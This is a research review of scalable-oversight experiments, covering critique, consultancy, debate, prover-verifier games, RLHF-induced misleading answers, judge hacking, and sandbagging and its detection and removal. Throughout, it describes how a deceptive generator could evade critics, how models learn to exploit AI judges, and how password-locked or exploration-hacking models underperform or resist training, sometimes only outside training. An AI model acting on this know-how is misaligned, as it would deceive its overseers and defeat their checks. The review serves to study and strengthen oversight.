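Critique experiments provide some evidence about hidden errors, and there is no reason to think that critique works only on honest mistakes. In 2022, a model's critiques helped people find flaws that other people had deliberately hidden. Later critic models caught more hidden bugs than experienced programmers did.

But in nearly all of these experiments, a person or a program had planted a single error in one place. OpenAI notes that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, and that its work covered only errors that a critic can point out in one place. A deceptive generator could spread an error out on purpose. If it had a copy of the critic, it could also try many errors and keep one that the critic consistently missed, which is a much stricter filter than one miss in three attempts. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that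 the errors in their datasets may differ from those of deceptive models.

A catch rate from one of these experiments is therefore best read as applying to one way of making errors. Rates for automatic mutations probably overstate how often a critic would catch even an honest generator's mistakes. Even the rates for carefully hidden bugs are probably too high for a generator that searches for the critic's weaknesses. The experiments also rely on the critic to report the flaws it finds, which a critic with its own reasons to withhold them might not do.

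Critique experiments provide much less evidence about a generator that argues back. Some of the *FindTheFlaws* datasets include an argument for the wrong answer, but the argument is fixed in advance and can't respond to criticism. McAleese and colleagues suggest that a single round of critique may be much weaker than consultancy or debate, in which a model can explain problems to the user over several steps.

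Letting the generator reply could also make critique less effective, because if the critic raises false alarms, the generator can plausibly dismiss a valid criticism as one of them. Suppose a tenth of the code is buggy and the reviewer matches the average of Mahmud's 12 models, flagging 95.7 percent of the buggy code and 23.8 percent of the correct code. Only 31 percent of the flagged code would be buggy, so a generator that dismissed every criticism as a false alarm would be right 69 percent of the time. A judge who couldn't check the code would have good reason to believe it.

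With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the reviewer, 86 percent of the flagged code would be buggy, and the same excuse would usually be false. The two reviewers catch almost the same share of bugs, so a study that reported only catch rates would not show this difference.

The excuse is also less convincing when a critique contains something the judge can check. In the file-access example, a critic can write out the "/safedir_old" path, which the judge can check without trusting either model. Many flaws in long or technical answers can't be demonstrated so simply, and a skilled generator could choose those. To learn how often the generator's replies would succeed, experimenters have to let it defend its answer against a critic, as in proposer-critic debate.

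## Experiments in which models give their own answers

When a model answers each question itself, the wrong answers in a test are its own errors, and the experimenter doesn't have to assign anyone to defend them. The experimenter can also show judges the same answers under every method, so no method gets an easier set of mistakes. Four studies have used versions of this design. In some of them, consultancy does better relative to debate than it does when the experimenter assigns the answers, but judges still accept many of the models' own mistakes.

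### Assigned and chosen answers on the same questions

Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of consultancy and debate on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was always the consultant or debater. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In some tasks, the judge could not see an article that the other models had read. In the "closed" tasks, which included mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the other models. Another task combined text and images.

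When models were assigned answers, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Debate's advantage over no help was less consistent. On the hidden-article tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than alone, but all of them did better still when they could read the article. On closed tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Kenton and colleagues, like Roger, think that consultancy with assigned answers is probably a weak baseline.

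The experiments on open roles reused the transcripts in which the consultant's assigned answer matched Gemini's own. In open debate, they tracked the debater whose side matched Gemini's answer.

After publication, Kenton and colleagues found an error in their open-role results, and correcting it raised judges' accuracy in open consultancy. In the corrected results, judges are more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on the hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge does about equally well with both, while the weaker judges do better with open consultancy. Debate therefore doesn't keep the clear lead it has with assigned answers when the model chooses its own answer.

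Splitting the results by whether the model chose correctly shows why. Judges were slightly more accurate in open consultancy when the model chose the right answer, but much more accurate in open debate when it chose the wrong one. The paper plots these rates without giving the numbers, but it reports that judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices (*a* ≈ *w* in the earlier notation).

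The error share determines how much these two differences count. If a fraction *e* of the model's choices are wrong, open debate has the higher accuracy only when

gain on wrong choices / loss on right choices > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Gemini chose wrongly on 12 percent of the hidden-article questions, so to score higher overall, debate had to gain more than 7.3 points on wrong choices for every point it lost on right ones. The ratio is 5.3 for the closed tasks, where 16 percent of choices were wrong, and 2.4 for the image task, where 29 percent were wrong. If half the choices were wrong, it would be 1. Open debate can therefore be much better at exposing mistakes and still score lower overall.

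For training, the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones matters more than its overall accuracy, because a judge who is equally convinced by both is no more useful than one who always accepts the model's answer.

Reusing old transcripts has two drawbacks. The judges had no reason to think that the consultant preferred the answer it was defending, and they would probably have deferred to it more if they had known that it did. The model also could not pick an answer for its persuasiveness, whereas in Roger's version of open consultancy it could.

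The results also suggest that a model's own mistakes are harder to catch than assigned wrong answers. Judges were less accurate when consultants defended wrong answers they would have chosen themselves than when they defended assigned wrong answers in general. There was little difference for right answers. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because models make mistakes on harder questions. Models may also argue better for answers they believe, as Carro and colleagues found with contested questions. Either way, the value of *w* from an experiment with assigned answers may be too low even for an honest model.

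Some of the judges' errors had little to do with how the answers were chosen. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the debaters were assigned their answers and the strongest judge chose the wrong one. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and six of them had an ambiguous question.

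### People who know that the model is usually right

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 online participants answered two-choice questions on specialist subjects with help from an early version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually right. Before and after talking to the model, they estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

The researchers predicted that people working with the model would beat the model alone, but participants scored 0.71 and the model 0.75. Because there were only two options, rejecting a wrong answer always meant choosing the right one. The 4-point gap therefore means that for every 100 questions, participants rejected about four more of the model's right answers than its wrong ones.

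Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. The arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but they did help when the model was wrong. That result was exploratory, so it needs confirmation in a new experiment.

When a quarter of the model's answers are wrong, a gain in accuracy on those answers must be three times as large as the loss on the right ones to offset it. If half the answers had been wrong, the same behavior from participants could have made the two-sided arguments look successful.

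The second study gave participants long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the answers online. One group also received structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them, but it gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their online research, even when the answers were wrong. The guidance may have directed people's research away from mistakes in the answers, since the same model wrote both.

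Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more optimistic study, in which Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed.

In the reanalysis, participants were significantly less likely to answer factual MMLU questions correctly when they had more than one exchange with the model, and a replication found the same pattern. This suggests a simpler explanation, that participants could have beaten the model by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to it on the rest. That strategy requires no ability to detect the model's errors, and it becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

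The number of exchanges was not randomly assigned. People probably talked longer about questions they found difficult, so the longer conversations may not have caused the mistakes. But the reanalysis gives a good reason to test people on subjects they know little about, as the first study did.

### Consultancy and debate on the same answers

Elasky and colleagues' May 2026 comparison controls the errors more tightly, because judges in every format assessed the same answers from the proposer. It used 976 programming contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

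The baseline was open consultancy, and the debates followed the proposer-critic format. The critic was another copy of the proposer model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family.

The main measure was macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores. For wrong answers, precision is the fraction of the judge's rejections that are correct, and recall is the fraction of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The F1 score combines them:

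F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. The second uses the same formula to measure how well the judge accepts right answers.

With the larger pair of Qwen models, for example, about 737 of every 1,000 programs in debate were right and 263 were wrong. The judge accepted about 703 of the right programs and 87 of the wrong ones. Its F1 score was 0.92 for right answers and 0.74 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 was 0.83. A judge that accepted every program would have had an accuracy of 0.74 but a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

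The table below shows the effect of adding the critic. Its acceptance rates are approximate because they combine the published error counts with the proposers' solve rates.

| Proposer and judge | Task | Wrong answers accepted: consultancy, debate | Right answers accepted: consultancy, debate | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 61%, 33% | 95%, 95% | +14.0 points |
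| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 49%, 22% | 99%, 100% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 70%, 47% | 96%, 99% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 42%, 42% | 93%, 95% | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 38%, 43% | 84%, 88% | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted far fewer wrong answers and at least as many right ones. Elasky and colleagues report that false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, but they measure this as a share of all answers. As a share of wrong answers, false positives fell by 23 to 28 points.

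Macro-F1 can favor debate over consultancy even when debate is no better at helping judges tell right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are right and judges guess at random, a judge who accepts half of the answers has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90 percent has a macro-F1 of 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept answers, which could lower its score in the same way.

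This bias doesn't explain the main result. Balanced accuracy doesn't have it, since both guessing judges score 0.50. Calculated from the rates in the table, balanced accuracy rises by 13 or 14 points with debate in the first three pairings and changes by about a point or less in the other two.

Unlike the people in the study by Recchia and colleagues, these judges were right more often than if they had always accepted the answer. This was true in every pairing, with or without a critic. For the Gemini pair, always accepting the answer would have been right 62.5 percent of the time, while the judge was right in about 81 percent of consultancies and 92 percent of debates.

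### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them.

Whether debate works depends on whether the critic can provide information that the judge could not have found alone. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since this was true of the strong model in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic accepted about 53 percent of wrong answers, while the judge accepted about 40 percent when it saw only the answer, so the critic had little to offer.

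One successful debate was about a program that had to construct a tree with a given number of nodes and subtree sizes that added up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1. With three nodes, for example, the program wrongly allowed totals of 3 and 4.

Without a critic, the judge checked the examples in the problem and one trivial case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge worked out the minimum itself, then wrote a new test that the program failed.

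In a failed debate with the gpt-oss models, the critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge accepted the program with 99 percent confidence, citing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain.

To measure how often judges checked the work, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges did some checking of their own in 78 to 100 percent of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of consultancies but only 16 to 31 percent of debates, depending on whether the format included rebuttals. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less when there was a critic. No person verified Claude's labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by small samples.

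The evidence for the two conditions comes from only five pairings. In each, the conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether each one matters separately. The successful pairings also included the most capable models.

Even in the successful pairings, the judge depended heavily on the critic. The judge's macro-F1 in debate was within 3 points of the critic's. The critic agreed with about 27 percent of the larger Qwen model's wrong answers, 22 percent of Gemini's and 51 percent of Opus's. On the logic puzzles, critics rarely objected to correct answers, so following them did little harm. On programming problems, they sometimes reported faults that didn't exist because they had traced the code incorrectly.

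### One critique instead of a debate

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and this statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. The short version was also much cheaper, at about $0.13 per puzzle for the Gemini pair, compared with $0.49 for the full debate.

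This helps show whether a generator can persuade a judge to dismiss a valid criticism, which the critique experiments left open. Adding the proposers' rebuttals made little difference. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted went from about 30 to 33 percent for the larger Qwen pair, from 25 to 22 percent for Gemini and from 49 to 47 percent for Opus. But these proposers were defending their own best answers, and nobody had trained them to persuade the judge.

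A second consultant did not help in the same way. Elasky and colleagues had two Qwen consultants answer the programming problems independently and defend their own solutions. Compared with a single consultant, this produced no detectable gain for the larger pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller pair. Extra text from another strong model is not enough if that model doesn't examine the answer under review.

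The size of debate's advantage also depends on the judge's instructions. Under the original instructions, judges had to distrust the proposer's defense and devise their own check. Some judges responded by inventing bugs. In one case, both the proposer and the critic correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it because of an error that an explicit condition in the code prevented.

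When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pair, consultancy improved and debate hardly changed. Using a stronger judge had a similar effect.

| Judge for Qwen3.5-122B's programs | Instructions | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
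| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points, not significant |

About half of the original 14-point advantage therefore came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse at consultancy, so 7.3 points is a better estimate for this pairing. However, the simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

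The results also depend on reliable answer keys. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate appeared to make judges accept 90 percent of wrong programs, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task, for example, asked for a series of dates including both the start and the end, but its test required one date fewer. Both debaters wrote sensible programs and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test and were counted as wrong. An automated review found at least one problem in 57 percent of the tasks.

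These faulty tests made correct judgments look like failures of oversight, as the faulty labels did in Mahmud's study. To reduce this risk, the main experiments used both programming tasks with better tests and puzzles with exact answers.

### Experts who disagree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented in July 2026, compares debate with a cooperative method. Two expert models first answered difficult multiple-choice questions independently, so the wrong answers were the models' own mistakes. The researchers kept 620 questions on which exactly one expert was right.

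In debate, each expert defended its first answer for five turns and could not switch. In the cooperative version, both experts were meant to find the correct answer. At each turn, they identified their main point of disagreement, called the crux, and decided whether to keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model then read the exchange and gave its verdict.

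Neither version included a dishonest model. The researchers explicitly assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say both methods would be similarly vulnerable to a dishonest expert, but did not test this.

The table below shows average accuracy across three question sets and two judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
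|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the better expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate averaged 49.2 percent accuracy, no better than choosing between the two experts at random. On the hardest question set, judges who saw debates were right only 33 to 44 percent of the time. The cooperative version did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. But with GPT-4o and Claude, separate arguments worked better than either kind of discussion.

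In the cooperative version, the experts reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the agreed answers were correct. An overseer who knew which expert had the better record could have been slightly more accurate on average by always taking that expert's first answer.

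This makes the method more useful for combining the knowledge of honest experts than for checking whether an expert is honest. The advantage also disappeared with stronger judges. In an additional test with GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with cooperation than with debate, while the two stronger groups scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower.

The judge also never faced two experts who had independently made the same mistake, because the questions were chosen so that one expert was always right. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critics agreed with between a fifth and a half of the proposers' wrong answers, so shared mistakes are common enough to matter.

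### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

These experiments avoid much of the artificiality of assigned answers. They are better than experiments that assign answers by coin flip for estimating how well a method would catch the mistakes of an honest but unreliable model.

However, none of the models was trying to get a wrong answer accepted. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had trained the models to be honest, among other things, which could make them worse at arguing dishonestly. The small effect of the proposers' rebuttals is also weak evidence of how well a model with an incentive to mislead could distract the judge from a valid objection.

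The critic is another possible weakness. Elasky and colleagues let it agree with the proposer because forcing it to object would sometimes make it argue for something false. That makes sense when both models are trying to be right, but if the same deceptive model played both roles, the critic could endorse the proposer's wrong answer. The judges who benefited most from an honest critic might then be easy to mislead.

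Models also gave up many right answers in the cooperative discussions. In turns where GPT-4o held the right answer, it switched to its partner's wrong one about 86 percent of the time. It gave up wrong answers at almost the same rate, 87 percent, so whether it switched had little to do with which answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up right answers 44 percent of the time, and Kimi K2 Thinking did so 27 percent of the time. Their partners were trying to find the truth, and partners trying to mislead them might have talked them out of right answers more often.

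## Experiments with models trained to mislead or to underperform

A model instructed to defend a wrong answer has to guess what will convince the judge. Training removes much of the guesswork. The model writes many answers, and training makes answers like the ones the judge accepts more common. If the judge tends to miss a certain kind of error, answers with that error also become more common, even if nobody wanted the model to deceive.

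In an invented example, a judge accepts 80 percent of subtle errors and 20 percent of obvious ones, and a tenth of the generator's wrong answers are subtle. The false acceptance rate *w* starts at 0.26. If each round of training reweights the two kinds of error in proportion to how often the judge accepts them, *w* rises to 0.38 after one round, 0.58 after two and 0.73 after three. The increase comes entirely from the growing share of subtle errors, since the judge still accepts each kind at the same rate.

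Khan and colleagues picked the most persuasive of many arguments. This method also favors arguments that exploit a judge's weaknesses, but it does not train the model that writes them.

### A prover rewarded for wrong solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions. They mainly wanted correct solutions that people could check easily, and they used the deceptive ones to train a checker. A "prover" from the GPT-4 family solved grade-school mathematics problems, and the checker, a much smaller "verifier", scored how likely each solution was to be right. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

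For each problem, the researchers randomly told the prover to be "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round of training had three steps:

1. They trained the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. They froze the verifier and trained the prover by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more common.
3. They added the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training examples and started again with fresh copies of both models.

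The reward depended on *V*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of a batch of attempts at the same problem in the same role. If *V* was above zero, the reward was *V* for a solution that fit the role (correct for a helpful prover, incorrect for a sneaky one) and −*V* for one that didn't. If *V* was zero or below, the reward was −1. Each prover therefore got the most reward for solutions that fit its role and scored well above average.

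In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's right ones. This took more training in later rounds. To check whether the delay was a side effect of one model playing both roles, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers, which also took longer to fool later verifiers. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack on verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

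Contractors also judged solutions under a strict time limit. Over the rounds, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. This suggests that people in a hurry also tend to miss the errors that a small model misses. However, the evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker because it comes from a pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

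Training can also make a model's work harder for people to judge even when nothing in that training favors wrong answers. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for correct answers, contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than the original model's. A fall in a judge's accuracy after training therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to mislead.

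The choice of reward affected how useful the sneaky prover was. One alternative penalized every solution that didn't fit the role, however convincing it was. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles then developed different writing styles, which the verifier could tell apart without learning to recognize mistakes. A judge trained against such a prover could look robust and still fail against a deceptive model that writes in an ordinary style.

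The helpful prover was also less accurate, solving about 60 percent of the problems compared with 80 percent for a model rewarded only for being right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and a "translator" rewrite the solution in an easily checked form while keeping its answer. The translator's accuracy was 56.9 percent, against 57.0 for the solver, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3 percent. A sneaky translator again needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round. Kim and Lee used small, older models and did not test people.

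In both studies, the experimenters gave the model the goal of deceiving, and the model learned how to do it. The setup resembles consultancy with assigned answers, since the verifier sees one solution and no rebuttal. But here the dishonest prover was trained against that verifier, which had itself been trained against earlier dishonest provers.

### Misleading answers that nobody asked for

To train a model on human approval, developers commonly build a reward model that predicts how people would rate an answer, then train the main model to score well with it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training alone makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on story questions and programming problems, without telling them to deceive or directly rewarding deception. For programming, they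 rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, which resembled how people checked the code.

Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten minutes to judge a program. They did not know whether the answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted: before, after | All verdicts that were mistaken: before, after |
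|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

After training, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models' accuracy barely improved. To measure how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, Wen and colleagues used only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain why that rate rose. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since on programming problems they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

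In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in this setup caused much of the effect. The training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story. Because the model being trained could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, the model could learn little besides how to sound right.

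Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased, instead of stagnating. When they restored the cuts but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming models, for which the code had also cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

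The increases in the table still come from real people judging real outputs. They show what can happen when a reward hardly depends on the truth, but they are poor evidence of how often normal training has this result. They also don't closely match the usual concern in scalable oversight, which is that the generator can tell which answer is right but the judge can't.

Later experiments with AI judges avoid this problem. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the generator could solve most of the problems, but training without a critic still taught it to exploit the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, one trick unrelated to the mathematics appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

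Errors learned in training can look like honest mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploited AI judges of grade-school mathematics, and that the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions. As in the invented example, training had made the model more likely to make mistakes that the judge missed.

Learned deception may also work on judges not used in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained against judges that reason before giving a score. The models scored well by producing adversarial outputs that also did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with AI judges. Replacing the judge after training therefore does not reliably expose what a model has learned.

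### Training models to win debates

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories the judge could not see. In one version the model debated copies of itself, and in the other it argued alone as a consultant. The reward was the judge's confidence in the side the model was defending, so the training did not use the correct answers.

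The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with the consultant 72 percent of the time, although half of the answers assigned to the consultant were wrong. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training the consultants had no clear effect.

Accuracy was flat even though the judge accepted the consultant's answers much more often after training. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68 percent while the consultant's win rate rose from 36 to 52 percent, the judge's acceptance of right answers (*a*) rose from about 54 to 70 percent and its acceptance of wrong ones (*w*) from about 18 to 34 percent. Training would then have nearly doubled *w*, and accuracy would have held steady only because *a* rose by the same amount. If most of the answers had been wrong, the same training would have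 lowered accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with three forms of consultancy, to find out which part of debate helps.

| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written independently | 75% |
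| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine points of accuracy between single consultancy and debate come from hearing a case for each answer. The other two could come from rebuttal or from training, because the researchers had trained the consultants to argue alone. Debates with only one speech per side, and so no rebuttals, were just as accurate as longer ones. Comparing debate only with single consultancy can therefore lead researchers to credit rebuttals with a benefit that comes mostly from presenting both sides.

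A second consultant helped here because one of the two always had the right answer. Adding a second consultant did not help in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where consultants defended their own answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues likewise found that the judge was exploited faster when shown two of the generator's solutions side by side than when shown one.

Competition can also teach a critic to mislead. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, similar to their own, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They think their own results were better partly because the other study used easier problems, which left its model little to learn about mathematics. But they also expect debate training to teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, as their own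 experiment did by limiting the length of critiques.

When the researchers weakened the judge, their critic also relied mainly on bluffs. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable, even though neither side argued as the researchers had hoped. Rebuttal mattered more here than in the study by Arnesen and colleagues, perhaps because this judge could check little itself and faced a critic with more practice at misleading it.

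### Models built to underperform

A sandbagging model poses a different problem, because its wrong answers may look ordinary. The judge can't see the better answer the model could have given.

Researchers usually make a capable model underperform by "password-locking" it, which means training it to perform badly unless its prompt contains a particular cue. Supplying the cue reveals the model's real ability, so the researchers know that it was underperforming.

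*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organized by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag by answering like a much smaller model, one on many kinds of task and the other only on a computer security task. The other three were benign, but the team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

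In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and was confident that only one model was fit for deployment, but that model was sandbagging.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on correct demonstrations. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one benign model, but dropped its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger. It scored two out of five, while coin flips would average 2.5. The team ran out of time to use its best method on every model, and later analysis suggested that it would have done better if it had.

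That method was to train a model on the task and see whether it suddenly improved. A single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Detecting sandbagging was harder than removing it, because the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own. They also trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about doing so and left no such reasoning for the blue team to find. The contest had only one blue team and ten models, counting a practice game, so it can't provide a general detection rate.

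The most important detail for comparisons of oversight methods may be that the sandbaggers' wrong answers closely resembled a weaker model's natural errors, because the red team trained them to imitate that model. A judge would probably accept about as many of these wrong answers as it would from an honest weak model, so *w* alone would not reveal the deception.

### Training sandbagging away

Correct demonstrations are hard to get when a model is more capable than its supervisors. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* examines this case using mathematics, science and programming problems. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, the sandbagging model was a version of gpt-oss-120b that gave plausible wrong answers in up to 90 percent of cases. The supervisors were GPT-4o mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

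The approach that worked reliably had two stages. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, first stopped the model from sandbagging, even though the examples came from a weaker model. Reinforcement learning then brought out the rest of the model's ability. Fine-tuning alone was not enough when the supervisor was much weaker, and reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit the supervisor instead of doing better work.

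Reinforcement learning depends on the model sometimes producing good work to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied models that undermine this process by changing what they try during training. They fine-tuned models to resist reinforcement learning by underperforming selectively. These models resisted training meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, while still performing well on related tasks. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about such resistance when they know enough about their training.

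The two-stage approach also has a serious limitation. It works only if the model can't tell training from deployment. A model that can tell them apart may do good work during training and go back to sandbagging afterward, in which case its training scores would overstate how well it performs in deployment.

A countermeasure against sandbagging may also work for the wrong reason. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, researchers told models to sandbag through the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. Their countermeasures restored performance, but only because the training had damaged the models' general ability to follow system prompts. The researchers wanted to repeat the test on models trained to sandbag, but had trouble making any that withstood even weak countermeasures. The same explanation could apply wherever a system prompt triggers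 sandbagging, as it does in The Decoder's description of the gpt-oss model.

### Whether instructed deception resembles learned deception

A model trained to deceive may not deceive in the sense that worries researchers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish conditioned deception, such as an opossum playing dead, from tactical deception, such as a poker player's bluff. The poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and wouldn't bluff an opponent who could not be fooled. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever it sees a certain cue may show only conditioned deception, and so may a password-locked model.

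Models instructed to deceive raise two other doubts. Such a model may be playing a character without aiming to make anyone believe something false. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. They conclude that researchers lack enough clear examples of strategic deception to test a detector properly. They recommend checking whether a particular case is strategic deception by changing the model's circumstances and beliefs and seeing whether its behavior changes accordingly.

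Wen and colleagues compared intended and unintended deception directly, using a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They tested this kind of probe on a "sleeper agent", a model whose developers had fine-tuned it to write flawed code when a trigger was present. The probe separated good programs from bad ones with a score of 99.3 percent, where guessing scores 50. On programs from their own model, which was trained for approval, this kind of probe did little better than guessing.

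One explanation is that the two kinds of deception look different inside a model. Another is that the approval-trained model often didn't know its programs were wrong, so there was no deception for a probe to find. The results don't show which explanation is right, but in either case, a probe's high score on the sleeper agent is a poor guide to how well it will catch misleading answers that arise in training.

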